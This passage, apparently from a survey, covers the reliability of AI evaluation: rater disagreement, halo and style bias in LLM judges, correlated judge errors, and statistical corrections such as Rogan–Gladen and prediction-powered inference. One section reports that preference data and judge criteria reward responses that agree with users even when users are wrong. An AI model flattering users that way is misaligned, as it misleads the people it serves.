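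The direction of the result is convincing, but its size is hard to interpret because averages vary little among responses of similar quality and the divisive subsets are small (the top 2% of 750 responses is only 15). The average is also less certain when people disagree. If 25 ratings are spread evenly from 1 to 5, their average has a standard error of about 0.28 points, which can exceed the difference between two responses. Even a perfect predictor of people's true average opinion would therefore correlate less well with the measured average on divisive responses. The comparison also doesn't show whether an individual person would have matched the average better than the models did. With 25 ratings per response, the held-out method of He and colleagues could test this.

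### Noise, or different values

Whether a drop like this counts against the automated signals depends on why people disagree. Calderon et al. list untrained crowd workers, unsuitable annotators, unclear guidelines and inherently subjective tasks as causes. The first three are faults in the measurement. If two people disagree about whether a medical answer states the right dose, at least one of them is wrong, and collecting more ratings or finding better raters brings the pooled label closer to the truth. But two people who disagree about whether a joke is in bad taste may both be reporting their views accurately, and more ratings will only measure the division more precisely. He et al. call it a "ground-truth illusion" to treat a pooled label as the one correct answer to a subjective question like this.

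Evaluators can partly separate noise in the ratings from real differences in values. Asking the same people again shows how much disagreement comes from raters changing their own answers. In the *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* study, participants repeated only 68% of their choices after three days, so even people with identical tastes would often have disagreed. Clearer guidelines should reduce disagreement caused by misunderstanding and leave most differences in values intact. Ratings across many items can also show whether one rater is severe about everything, which calls for a correction, or whether a group of raters consistently objects to one kind of response, probably for a reason. Most of these checks require knowing who gave each rating, so they can't be run on the released data on code summaries, which contain three ratings per summary but no annotator identities.

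Combining ratings into a majority label or an average reduces noise, but it discards information about how raters' values differ. Suppose five raters assess blunt criticism of users' essays, and three always find it helpful while two always find it hostile. The majority label for every blunt response is "acceptable", so a model that is always blunt scores 100%, even though two of the five raters rejected everything it wrote. Similarly, a response that everyone rates 3 has the same mean as one that half the raters give 1 and the other half give 5, but a developer might use the first as a safe default and offer the second only to users who ask for it.

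The coefficients and tests above mostly reward a judge for reproducing the shared view. Calderon and colleagues prove that the best possible judge in their test always predicts the annotators' majority vote or, for numerical scores, their mean. Such a judge would get a perfect result without ever representing the two raters who dislike blunt criticism. Calderon and colleagues offer a modified version of the test for tasks where minority opinions matter, and *AltRA-Test* recommends running its test separately for each group of annotators when the aim is to represent different perspectives.

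## Whether the signals are separate evidence

People usually take agreement among several evaluators as support for a conclusion. The Marquis de Condorcet showed mathematically in 1785 that if voters are right more often than wrong and vote independently, adding voters makes the majority more likely to be right. Suppose three evaluators each choose between two labels and are right on 80% of responses. If their errors are independent, the majority label is correct for 89.6% of responses, and a unanimous label is correct 98.5% of the time. If all three make the same errors, they agree on every response but are still wrong on 20% of them.

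Treating agreement among evaluators as stronger evidence than a single result assumes that they measure the same quality and that their errors are independent. If a reward model, an LLM judge and a crowd worker all respond to polished writing, they will agree about which answers are polished, but that doesn't help if the goal is to measure accuracy. Two evaluators that both measure accuracy may still make the same mistakes if they learned from the same data.

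### The multitrait-multimethod matrix

*Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix* (Campbell and Fiske, 1959) gave psychologists a test of whether different methods measure the same quality. It observes that every score mixes the trait being measured with effects of the method. It treats reliability as agreement between very similar methods and validity as agreement between very different ones, with a continuum in between. On this view, agreement between an LLM judge and people is stronger evidence of validity than agreement between two LLM judges with similar prompts, which mostly shows reliability.

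Their matrix is a table of correlations between the scores that several methods give for several traits. In this invented example, people, an LLM judge and reward models score the same responses for helpfulness and honesty. A reward model gives only one number, so the example uses two reward models, one for each trait. The correlations between different methods' scores for the same trait are in bold.

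| | People: helpful | People: honest | Judge: helpful | Judge: honest | Reward model: helpful |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People: honest | 0.45 | | | | |
| Judge: helpful | **0.60** | 0.40 | | | |
| Judge: honest | 0.50 | **0.35** | 0.80 | | |
| Reward model: helpful | **0.55** | 0.30 | **0.65** | 0.60 | |
| Reward model: honest | 0.50 | **0.25** | 0.60 | **0.55** | 0.85 |

Campbell and Fiske set out four requirements:

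1. Different methods' scores for the same trait should correlate well above zero. All the bold values do.
2. Those correlations should be higher than the ones between different traits measured by different methods. The judge's honesty score fails, because it correlates at 0.35 with people's honesty ratings but at 0.50 with their helpfulness ratings.
3. They should also be higher than the correlations between different traits measured by the same method. The judge's two scores correlate at 0.80 with each other, but only at 0.60 and 0.35 with their human counterparts.
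4. The traits should relate to one another in the same pattern whichever method measures them. Two traits have only one relation to compare, so this check needs at least a third, such as harmlessness.

The judge's two scores largely reflect one general impression of the response. The same is true of the reward models' scores, and their honesty score agrees better with the judge's (0.55) than with people's (0.25). An evaluator who looked only at the automated scores might conclude that two signals confirm the model's honesty, when both mostly reflect how good the response seems overall.

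Psychologists call this a halo effect, and it is common in human ratings. Campbell and Fiske reprint data from 1934 in which schoolchildren rated one another's character and also took a word-association test. The peer ratings of courtesy and honesty correlated at 0.74, but peer-rated honesty correlated at only 0.12 with honesty on the test. Noise doesn't explain a correlation that low, because two honesty measures with these reliabilities (0.80 and 0.38) could have correlated at about 0.55 if they had measured the same trait.

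A high correlation between a judge's two scores can also be correct, because the qualities may occur together in the responses. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* reports that human ratings of correctness and helpfulness correlate at 0.94 in HelpSteer2, a public rating set that some reward models train on. On that data, a judge that couldn't tell the two apart would look almost as good as one that could. The test works better on responses that are high in one quality and low in the other, such as a confident, well-organised answer with an invented citation. Noise in the human ratings also limits how well a judge can correlate with them. If people's honesty ratings had a reliability of 0.5, even a perfect judge of honesty would correlate with them at only 0.71.

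It is also unclear whether LLM judges have a stronger halo than people. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, had 12 LLM judges score student essays on several criteria and measured halo as how much the sub-scores still moved together after a Rasch model had accounted for essay quality. In the planned comparison, the judges showed more halo than trained human raters (0.26 against 0.15), but the judges had scored Portuguese essays and the people English ones. When both scored the same English essays on the same criteria, the result reversed. The judges' median was 0.19 on one set of essays and 0.37 on another, while the human raters ranged from 0.36 to 0.59. Sunkavalli considers the question open. Asking for each criterion in a separate call cut the median halo of six cheap judges from 0.31 to 0.16.

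### Style bias

Style is the best-known candidate for what makes up such a general impression. In *Style Outweighs Substance*, Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues (2024) studied Arena-Hard-Auto, a benchmark on which an LLM judge compares a model's answers with those of a baseline model. They asked judges for an overall preference and for separate verdicts on five criteria. Across the models they tested, the overall score had an average correlation over four judges of 0.999 with style, 0.88 with correctness, 0.73 with safety and 0.11 with conciseness.

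Those correlations can't show that style drove the verdicts, since a judge that already prefers an answer may also give it a better style score. So the researchers also altered one model's answers and measured how far its benchmark score fell. Rewriting the answers in a sarcastic tone lowered the score by 96%, and making them as short as possible lowered it by 63%. Changing one important fact in each answer reduced it by only 13%. The changes differed in size, because a sarcastic rewrite affects every sentence and a factual error affects only one. Still, this judge, GPT-4o-mini, penalised sarcasm far more heavily than factual errors, while most users would probably mind a wrong answer more than a sarcastic one.

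People may share some of these tastes. Feuer and colleagues compared rankings of eight leading models on four benchmarks. LiveBench and HELM, which check answers against a key, correlated at 0.94. Arena-Hard, which uses an LLM judge, correlated at 0.81 with Chatbot Arena, where members of the public vote for the answer they prefer. Correlations between the first pair and the second were only 0.40 to 0.68. These figures are imprecise because they cover only eight models, but they resemble the third failure in the matrix above, with the human votes agreeing with the judge.

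These judges date from 2024 or earlier, and newer results are more mixed. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) cites an audit of 21 judges, covering about 541,000 judgements, that found almost no bias towards longer answers. But it also shows that the labels behind such tests often reward surface form. On five public datasets, simple predictors that used only the form of the two responses reproduced 55% to 67% of the labels, including 67.4% of the human votes in MT-Bench. RewardBench, a widely used test of reward models, was designed to control for length by ensuring that the correct response was no longer than the incorrect one. This reversed the bias, so choosing the shorter response gives the right answer on 59.7% of pairs.

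If a surface rule matches 67% of human votes, a judge could match as many without assessing the content. Agreement with those votes is therefore weak evidence that a judge or reward model measures content. The rule's match rate doesn't prove that people voted for form, because better answers may also be better organised.

Chen and colleagues also tested whether judges respond to content. Seven judges assessed whether scientific claims went further than their evidence. The researchers compared harmless edits, which changed only wording, length or formatting, with edits that changed whether the claim was justified, as human annotators confirmed. They converted each judge's graded scores into verdicts using a cut-off, set so that the judge kept its verdict after at least 90% of the harmless edits. On average, the judges kept their verdicts after 94.5% of the harmless edits, but changed them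 after only 31.9% of the edits that affected justification. They were better at detecting edits that broadened a claim than edits that made it more confident. Some of this insensitivity may come from the cut-off, since a score can change without crossing it. Even so, a judge can ignore style and still miss most of what it should detect, so a test of validity needs to measure sensitivity to content as well as style bias.

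Noise in the human ratings can also look like a style bias in the judges. In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (Contreras, 2026), 151 people and three LLM judges rated the behaviour of 25 models on five traits. The correlation between people's and judges' average scores for the models ranged from 0.25 for deference to 0.63 for guardedness, with a mean of 0.51 across traits. For verbosity, the judges' scores correlated with word count at 0.87 and people's at 0.44, which Contreras presents as an example of judges' known bias towards length. But people's average verbosity ratings had a reliability of only 0.31. Correcting for that raises their correlation with word count to about 0.79, which removes most of the difference.

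Another result in the same study is harder to explain by noise. On responsiveness, a trait close to helpfulness, the models' self-descriptions in questionnaires correlated at 0.53 with the LLM judges' ratings of their actual responses, but at only 0.18 with people's ratings, or 0.26 after correcting for noise. Language models may rate responses by a shared standard that people don't fully share, and agreement among three LLM judges would not reveal this. The evidence is suggestive at best, because it comes from 25 models and one comparison that only just reached statistical significance.

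### The same order with different standards

Signals can measure the same quality but apply different standards to it. The Rasch model described earlier treats this difference as severity, and it can be large. Sunkavalli's 12 judges scored 977 practice essays for Brazil's national secondary-school exam from 0 to 1,000. The most lenient judge averaged 30 points above the human scores and the harshest 189 points below, a spread of 219 points. Every judge's correlation with the human scores was between 0.47 and 0.56, so the correlations did not reveal the spread. On English essays, two trained human raters differed in average severity by about 1% of the scale, while the range across 11 judges was equal to 15% to 33% of the scale. A range across 11 judges is expected to exceed a gap between two people, but the judges' standard deviation was also 8 to 15 times as large as the human pair's.

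These differences matter whenever a score has to clear a pass mark. With a pass mark of 600, 56% of all the essays passed on the human scores but failed on the scores from one of the harsher judges. Updating a judge can have a similar effect. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored the same essays 133 points lower on average than Claude Sonnet 4.5, so a developer who switched from 4.5 to 4.6 could have mistaken the change for a decline in quality.

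Subtracting each judge's average offset, estimated from 100 essays with human scores, reduced the judges' typical error only from 191 points to 160. Most of the error was therefore disagreement about particular essays, not severity. On two of the four sets of English essays, the judges were also harsher on better essays, which a single offset can't correct.

Sachdeva and Boudol also found differences in severity on hate speech. All nine language models in their main analysis called comments hateful more readily than the median human rater did. In a larger group of 33 models, more capable models tended to be less severe, though the correlation was moderate (0.52). The models were especially quick to apply the general label "hate speech", but generally slower than expected to say that a comment dehumanised people or called for violence or genocide. All nine models were also more severe on comments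 about Muslims than their overall severity predicted.

The models could agree closely without using the rating scale properly. On the violence question their Krippendorff's alpha was 0.76, but the steps of the scale were out of order, so some middle answers were never the most likely choice at any level of hatefulness. The study covers mostly English comments written by people, so these biases may not appear when models judge chatbot responses.

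A judge's leniency also depends on how evaluators set it up. In *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026) had ten reasoning models mark 600 answers as correct or incorrect. Switching models changed the judge's leniency by up to 56.1 percentage points, and giving more detailed instructions lowered it by 28.9 points, although accuracy rarely changed much. Two judges can therefore agree that a model is acceptable because both are lenient, and equally accurate judges can disagree because one is more lenient than the other.

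### Nine judges worth about two votes

Even signals that measure the right quality may be wrong on the same items. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how often this happens with nine language models from seven developers, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The models performed natural-language inference, which means deciding whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither. Kohli took 1,000 sentence pairs from a dataset with 100 human labels per pair and treated the most common label as correct.

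For each judge, Kohli recorded which pairs it got wrong, then correlated these records for every two judges. The average correlation was 0.391. A formula from survey statistics converts such a correlation into an effective number of votes. Suppose n judges make errors of equal variance σ², and the errors of any two judges correlate at r. The variance of the judges' average is then

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{n}\,\bigl(1 + (n-1)\,r\bigr)$$

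With independent judges it would be σ² divided by their number. The panel is therefore as precise as this many independent judges:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\,r}$$

For nine judges and r = 0.391, the result is 9 / 4.13, or 2.18 votes. As n grows, the effective number of votes approaches but never exceeds 1/r.

| Judges | Effective votes if r = 0.1 | Effective votes if r = 0.391 |
|---|---|---|
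| 3 | 2.50 | 1.68 |
| 5 | 3.57 | 1.95 |
| 9 | 5.00 | 2.18 |
| 100 | 9.17 | 2.52 |
| Upper limit | 10.00 | 2.56 |

The panel's majority vote was right on 72.0% of pairs, compared with 71.8% for the best single judge. Kohli estimated that nine independent judges with the same individual error rates would have reached about 94%, even after allowing for some pairs being harder than others. All nine judges gave the same label to 319 pairs, and that label was wrong on 29 of them (9.1%). If the judges had been independent, about 0.02% of their unanimous labels would have been wrong.

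Changing the prompt or the sampling temperature made almost no difference. Asking the models to reason step by step made their errors more alike (correlation 0.456, 1.94 effective votes). Removing Gemini 2.5 Pro, whose errors closely matched those of Claude Sonnet 4.5, raised the panel's accuracy by 1.3 points.

### Why reweighting the votes does not help

The Dawid–Skene method, published in 1979, gives more weight to judges who seem more accurate, without knowing the correct labels. It starts with the majority votes as provisional labels and estimates how often each judge gives each label to items with a particular provisional label, such as "contradiction". It then uses these estimates to recalculate the probable label of every item, and repeats both steps until the results settle.

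On Kohli's data, Dawid–Skene was right on 70.7% of pairs, slightly worse than a plain majority vote. The method assumes that judges' errors are independent once the true label is known, so it treats agreement as a sign of accuracy. In an invented example of how this fails, five judges choose between two labels. Three are near copies that are right 70% of the time, and the other two are right 80% of the time and make independent errors. The three copies always form the majority, so Dawid–Skene estimates that they are always right and that the other two are right only 62% of the time. Its final labels are 70% correct, which is worse than using either of the better judges alone.

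Using the correct labels to reweight the judges hardly helped either, since reweighting can't supply information that none of them has. When Kohli weighted each judge by its measured accuracy, the panel reached 72.2%. Weights that accounted for correlations between judges improved the results on one dataset and worsened them on another. Across four datasets, the best of the stable methods closed at most 11% of the gap between the actual panel and an independent one.

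### How far the result applies to alignment evaluation

Deciding whether one sentence implies another is a poor stand-in for judging whether a chatbot's answer is safe and helpful. The texts are short, there are only three possible answers, and people often disagree about which is right. At least 80% of the annotators chose the same label for only 179 of the 1,000 pairs. On contested pairs, some of the judges' shared "errors" may be reasonable readings that a minority of people also hold. But ambiguity can't fully explain the shared errors, because the panel was still worth only 2.67 votes on the 179 clearer pairs.

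Kohli also ran the panel on 1,000 items from RewardBench, where judges choose the better of two responses, a task much closer to alignment evaluation. The panel was worth 1.99 independent votes. Its majority was right on 92.7% of items, compared with 95.5% for the best single judge. Kohli's rougher estimate for people is that ten human votes are worth 4.0 to 5.8 independent ones. Kohli drew the human labels at random from the pool for each item, so this estimate leaves out the effect of any habits that particular annotators share.

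A panel with a low effective number of votes can still be accurate, because that number describes how much the panel improves on its individual judges, and accurate judges leave less room for improvement. *SynthAVE* (Scarinci, Negri and colleagues, 2026) combined seven models with three prompts each to make 21 judges, which checked whether product descriptions supported a stated attribute such as colour. The judges' errors correlated at 0.36 on average, giving about 2.6 effective votes. No single judge did better than the majority. An expert audited 100 unanimous labels and overturned none, compared with 12 of 300 labels on which the judges had split. However, the text usually contains a clear answer in this task, and the audited labels also matched the ones that the dataset's creators had intended, so they already had support from outside the panel. With a sample of 100, the true error rate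 for unanimous labels could still be as high as 3%.

Automated judges appear less independent when they grade against written criteria. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* compares LLM judges with decision models, which are classifiers that return a probability for each permitted answer and write no text. The researchers checked three LLM judges on the 84 graded-criteria items where one decision model, Jev, was most confidently wrong. The judges repeated Jev's wrong answer in 242 of 252 verdicts (96.0%), whereas about half would have matched if the errors were independent. For a second decision model, the figure was 86.5%. On all seven datasets with graded criteria, the automated judges agreed with one another more than with the human labels.

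Part of this overlap may come from the human labels rather than the judges. Among items rated by several people, most of Jev's confident errors were on those the raters disagreed about. But the judges also repeated errors on items where the raters all agreed. Shared training data could be another cause, because the code for training the second decision model uses labels from a model closely related to one of the LLM judges.

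Choosing judges from different developers seems to help only a little. In Kohli's panel, errors correlated at about 0.44 for models from the same developer and 0.39 for models from different ones, and the three most similar pairs were all models from different developers. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) found a larger contrast among five open-weight judges, which disagreed 2.17 times as much across model families as within them after adjusting for how they used the scale. But mixing families still didn't reduce the number of judges needed for a reliable result. In *SynthAVE*, three models with one prompt each were right on 91.8% of items, compared with 89.9% for one model with three prompts.

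### Applying the formula to people, judges and reward models

Human ratings should add more evidence than another language model would, because people's errors have partly different causes from those of models. Suppose the errors of a judge and a reward model correlate at 0.5, and each correlates with the errors of human ratings at 0.1. The average correlation is then 0.233, so the three signals are worth 3 / (1 + 2 × 0.233), or about 2.05 independent votes.

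That figure is rough because an average doesn't show which signals are redundant. The judge and the reward model together are worth 1.33 votes, while the judge and the human ratings are worth 1.82. Adding human ratings to the two automated signals gains 0.71 votes, but adding the reward model to the judge and human ratings gains only 0.23. Kohli's alternative estimate, which doesn't assume equal correlations, gives 1.95 for all three. Both methods also assume that every signal's errors are equally large, which is unlikely for a pharmacist, a judge and a reward model. Under a simple majority vote, the judge and the reward model, which tend to fail together, can outvote the human ratings.

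The correlation of 0.1 with human errors could be too low, since reward models learn from human choices and evaluators select judges that match those choices. One possible shared error is a preference for responses that agree with the user. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, examined three sets of human preferences. In Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset, people preferred the more agreeable response in 35.5% of pairs and the less agreeable one in 24.9%. The gap was 8.6 percentage points in Chatbot Arena and only 1.5 in Community Alignment, which samples annotators from five countries.

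Much of that preference was legitimate, because the user was often right. But when users made false claims about moral or personal matters, Chatbot Arena voters still favoured the more agreeable response by 23.4 points, while Community Alignment annotators slightly favoured the less agreeable one. Criteria for LLM judges can introduce the same preference. When the researchers trained a small model on judge scores, criteria that emphasised values such as supportiveness and empathy led it to wrongly agree with users 2.95 percentage points more often than criteria that played these values down. They had deliberately chosen values likely to cause the problem, so ordinary criteria may have a smaller effect. If a developer's annotators and criteria both reward agreement, the same flattering answer could score well on all three signals.

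Evaluators can estimate these correlations on their own data, but they need a better reference than a single human rating. If the human rating is itself the reference, its error is zero by definition and can't correlate with anything. The held-out method described earlier avoids this by using one rater as the human signal and the average of the others as the reference. A noisy reference creates a different problem, because its mistakes look like errors that all the other signals share. If a judge and a reward model make unrelated errors with a variance of 1, and the reference has an error variance of 0.5, their errors measured against that reference will seem to correlate at 0.33. Correlations can also miss a shared bias if it is the same for every response. If all the signals are equally too lenient, their numerical errors can be uncorrelated while every average is too high.

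## Estimating human-rated quality from many automated scores and a few human ratings

An LLM judge that is too lenient can still be useful if evaluators can measure how lenient it is. They do this by comparing automated scores with human ratings on a human reference sample, the subset of responses that have both. They then use the difference to correct the average automated score over thousands of responses that no person has read.

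### Why a raw pass rate is biased

Evaluators often report the share of responses that a judge accepts. The accuracy of this pass rate depends on the judge's sensitivity, which is the share of acceptable responses it accepts, and its specificity, which is the share of unacceptable responses it rejects. For example, if a judge had a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7, and 600 of a model's 1,000 responses were acceptable, the judge would accept 540 of those 600 and wrongly accept 120 of the other 400. The pass rate would be 66%, but the true rate would be 60%.

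If $t$ is the true rate, Se the sensitivity and Sp the specificity, the expected pass rate $p$ is

$$p = t\,\text{Se} + (1-t)(1-\text{Sp})$$

For this judge, the formula gives:

| True rate | 20% | 40% | 60% | 75% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge's pass rate | 42% | 54% | 66% | 75% | 84% |

The two kinds of error cancel out only at a true rate of 75%. The measured pass rate is too high for models below that rate and too low for those above it. Differences between models also shrink, so a 30-point gap between true rates of 60% and 90% becomes 18 points.

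A judge that usually agrees with people can still give a biased estimate. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) prove in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* that a judge that agrees with people on 85% of responses can have a pass rate 15 points too high or too low, if all its errors go the same way. In *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, Arawjo (2026) simulated significance tests run directly on judge scores. The tests produced too many false positives, and for many agreement measures on numerical scores the risk was highest when the judge and people agreed almost perfectly. This is probably because such a judge adds little random noise, so even a slight bias towards one system looks significant.

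### Correcting for sensitivity and specificity

Epidemiologists have the same problem when they estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. The standard solution is the Rogan–Gladen correction, named after the authors of *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test* (1978). It rearranges the formula above. Collecting the terms that contain $t$ gives

$$p = t\,(\text{Se} + \text{Sp} - 1) + (1 - \text{Sp})$$

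and solving for $t$ gives

$$t = \frac{p + \text{Sp} - 1}{\text{Se} + \text{Sp} - 1}$$

In the example, this is (0.66 + 0.7 − 1) / (0.9 + 0.7 − 1) = 0.36 / 0.6, which recovers the true rate of 60%.

The denominator is Youden's J, which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that guesses. Dividing by J restores the gaps that the judge shrank, but it also magnifies any error in the pass rate. With a J of 0.6, an error of 1 point becomes 1.7 points. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) measured J for Mistral Large, which judged whether Gemma 3 12B had answered exam questions correctly. J was 0.40 for mathematics but only 0.09 for biology, which was statistically indistinguishable from guessing. With a J of 0.09, an error of 1 point becomes about 11 points.

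In practice, evaluators have to estimate sensitivity and specificity from the human reference sample. Suppose the judge accepts 66% of 10,000 responses, and people rate a random 200 of them (the numbers are again invented):

| | People accept | People reject | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge accepts | 104 | 26 | 130 |
| Judge rejects | 12 | 58 | 70 |
| Total | 116 | 84 | 200 |

The estimated sensitivity is 104/116, or 0.90, and the estimated specificity is 58/84, or 0.69. The corrected rate is 59.7%.

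Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, point out that this estimate has two sources of uncertainty. One is the limited number of responses that the judge assessed, and the other is the limited number of human labels behind the estimates of sensitivity and specificity. The approximate variance is

$$\frac{1}{J^2}\left[\frac{p(1-p)}{n} + (1-t)^2\,\frac{\text{Sp}(1-\text{Sp})}{m_0} + t^2\,\frac{\text{Se}(1-\text{Se})}{m_1}\right]$$

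where $n$ is the number of responses the judge assessed, and $m_0$ and $m_1$ are the numbers that people rejected and accepted in the reference sample. In the example, the 95% interval is 59.7% plus or minus 9.0 points. The judge's 10,000 verdicts contribute only 3% of the variance, so collecting more of them would hardly help.

Lee and colleagues add one correct and one incorrect verdict to each group of human labels before calculating the interval, to keep it accurate in small samples. They simulated a judge with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7, using 1,000 judged responses and 200 human labels. Their intervals contained the true rate about 95% of the time at every true rate they tried. Intervals around the raw pass rate almost never did, except near the true rate at which the judge's false passes and false fails cancel out.

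However, the correction can give a less precise estimate than the human ratings alone. People accepted 116 of the 200 responses, or 58%, with a margin of error of only 6.8 points. The Rogan–Gladen correction uses these ratings only to estimate the judge's error rates, not to estimate the model's acceptance rate directly. Lee and colleagues calculate that, for a judge with equal sensitivity and specificity and unlimited verdicts, the correction is more precise than human ratings alone only if both rates exceed about 85%. At 90%, it is more precise if the true acceptance rate is between 17% and 83%.

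Evaluators can reduce the uncertainty by choosing which kinds of response to label. Lee and colleagues recommend setting the number of unacceptable responses in the sample to

$$m_0 \approx \left(\frac{1}{p} - 1\right)\sqrt{\frac{1-\text{Sp}}{1-\text{Se}}}\; m_1$$

If the judge accepts 80% of responses and has equal error rates, this gives 40 unacceptable and 160 acceptable responses out of 200. Sensitivity matters more here because it affects more of the model's responses. Evaluators can't tell which responses are acceptable until people rate them, so they need an existing labelled collection or must keep collecting ratings until they have enough of each kind. Lee and colleagues suggest first estimating the error rates from a pilot of about ten responses of each kind.

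They also tested the correction on Chatbot Arena votes for six models, with GPT-4.1-mini as the judge and 10% of the votes as the reference sample. The correction reduced the bias in all six win rates. The 95% intervals contained the true win rate in 95% to 99% of trials, but they were 18 to 27 points wide, which is too wide to separate models of similar quality.

### Testing against a safety threshold

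Uncertainty about the judge's error rates matters even more when a model has to meet a threshold. *Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a model's failure rate is below a set limit. It calculates the share of responses the judge would flag if the model failed at exactly that limit, then lowers that share to allow for uncertainty in the judge's error rates.

In an invented example, a model passes if a test at the 5% significance level shows that its failure rate is below 10%. The LLM judge flags 70% of failures and 10% of acceptable responses, so it would flag 7% + 9% = 16% of all responses from a model with a 10% failure rate. If the evaluator knows these error rates exactly and has 10,000 verdicts from the judge, a model with a true failure rate of 9.0% has an even chance of passing. If the evaluator has to estimate the error rates from 200 human labels, 20 of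 them failures, the true failure rate must be 3.7% for the same chance. With the 200 human labels and no judge, it must be 6.5%.

Having to estimate the error rates causes a loss that Feng and colleagues call the "Oracle Gap", which affected every practical method in their main comparison. Their test also had less statistical power than versions of prediction-powered inference, the method described next. They accept the lower power because their test shows how the judge errs, which helps evaluators choose a better judge.

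### Prediction-powered inference

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, correct the average without separating the two kinds of error. If $Y$ is the human rating of a response and $f$ is the judge's score, then

$$E[Y] = E[f] - E[f - Y]$$

where $E$ means the average over all responses the model might give. The judge can score as many responses as needed to estimate the first term. The second term is the average gap between judge and human, which the reference sample supplies. With $N$ judged responses and $n$ human ratings, the estimate is

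$$\hat\mu = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} f_i \;-\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} (f_j - Y_j)$$

In the running example, the judge's scores average 0.66 on the 10,000 responses. On the 200 that people also rated, the judge's scores average 0.65 and the human ratings average 0.58, so the judge's average is 0.07 too high. The corrected estimate is 0.66 − 0.07 = 0.59.

The estimate is right on average no matter how inaccurate the judge is, because any bias appears in both terms and cancels out. The judge's accuracy affects only the estimate's precision. The variance is roughly $\text{Var}(f)/N + \text{Var}(f-Y)/n$. The first part is tiny when the judge has scored thousands of responses, and the second is small if the gap between judge and human is similar for every response. In the example, the gap has a variance of 0.185, compared with 0.244 for the human ratings, so the margin of error falls from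 6.8 points to 6.0.

Survey statisticians have long used the same formula, which they call the "difference estimator". Angelopoulos and colleagues extended the idea to regression coefficients and to quantiles such as the median, and showed how to calculate valid confidence intervals without assumptions about the model that makes the predictions.

The method mainly requires that the reference sample be a random sample of the responses under evaluation, or resemble one, and that the judge be independent of the human ratings in the sample. If an evaluator rewrites the judge's prompt until its verdicts match those 200 ratings, the gap between its verdicts and human ratings will be smaller in the sample than elsewhere, and the correction will be too small. Evaluators therefore need separate ratings for improving the judge and for correcting it.

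### How much the automated scores are worth

Plain prediction-powered inference gives the judge's scores full weight, even if they are poor. *PPI++* (2023) adds a weight, λ:

$$\hat\mu_\lambda = \bar Y_n + \lambda\,(\bar f_N - \bar f_n)$$

Here $\bar Y_n$ and $\bar f_n$ are the average human rating and judge score in the reference sample, and $\bar f_N$ is the average judge score over the large set. A weight of 0 gives the human average alone, and a weight of 1 gives plain prediction-powered inference. The estimate is unbiased for any fixed weight because the two judge averages have the same expected value.

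With unlimited judge scores, $\bar f_N$ has no sampling error, and the variance is

$$\frac{1}{n}\left[\text{Var}(Y) - 2\lambda\,\text{Cov}(Y,f) + \lambda^2\,\text{Var}(f)\right]$$

This is smallest when $\lambda = \text{Cov}(Y,f)/\text{Var}(f)$, the slope of the line that best predicts human ratings from judge scores. Substituting that weight gives a variance of

$$\frac{(1-\rho^2)\,\text{Var}(Y)}{n}$$

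where ρ is the correlation between human ratings and judge scores. Human ratings alone have a variance of $\text{Var}(Y)/n$, so $n$ ratings combined with the judge are worth $n/(1-\rho^2)$ ratings without it. If the correlation is 0.6, 200 ratings are worth 200 / 0.64, or about 312. They are worth 220 at a correlation of 0.3 and 556 at 0.8.

In the running example, the correlation is 0.61 and the best weight is 0.63, so the estimate is 0.58 + 0.63 × 0.01, or about 0.586. The table compares the methods on the same data.

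| Method | Estimate | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's raw pass rate | 66% | ±0.9 points |
| 200 human ratings alone | 58% | ±6.8 points |
| Rogan–Gladen correction | 60% | ±9.0 points |
| Prediction-powered inference | 59% | ±6.0 points |
| Weighted version | 59% | ±5.5 points |

The raw pass rate has the smallest margin only because that margin leaves out the judge's bias.

If the best weight is below 0.5, plain prediction-powered inference is less precise than using human ratings alone. The weighted version avoids this in large samples, but in small ones the weight is a noisy estimate and can add error. Arawjo's software stabilises the weight and reports nothing if there are fewer than 15 human labels. As a rule of thumb, Arawjo recommends using a judge if ρ² is at least 0.4 (a correlation of about 0.63) and considers it too poor to use if ρ² is below 0.2.

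In practice, adding automated scores to human ratings sometimes makes the estimate usefully more precise and sometimes doesn't help. Divekar (2026), in *Statistically Reliable LLM-Based Ranking Evaluation via Prediction-Powered Inference*, estimated how often the top four results of a shopping search were relevant. Adding Claude 3 Sonnet's judgements on 60,000 queries to 30 human-labelled ones reduced the standard error from 4.45 to 3.50, about what 48 human-labelled queries would give on their own. The judgements cost $946, but judging only 3,000 queries gave nearly the same standard error and should cost about a twentieth as much. Divekar found that the benefit levelled off at about 100 judged queries per human-labelled one.

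*Right Order, Wrong Scale* (2026) found no consistent benefit from using LLM judges to help estimate workers' average ratings on occupational tasks. The judges' scores explained at most 8.5% of the variation in individual ratings, so even in theory, combining them with 200 human ratings would be only as precise as using about 219 human ratings alone. In practice, the combined estimates were typically no more precise than those from human ratings alone, and their intervals were wider for every number of human ratings tested. Recalibrating the judges' scores reduced their average bias to almost zero, but giving every response the same score did nearly as well, so removing the average bias doesn't establish that a judge can tell good responses from bad ones.

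### Using reward scores

The Rogan–Gladen correction needs accept-or-reject verdicts, so a reward score would first need a cut-off, but prediction-powered inference can use the score directly. Gao, Sicilia and Shi (2026) explain in *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* that the automated scores don't have to be on the same scale as the human ratings. Even a score that falls as human ratings rise can help, because its best weight is negative.

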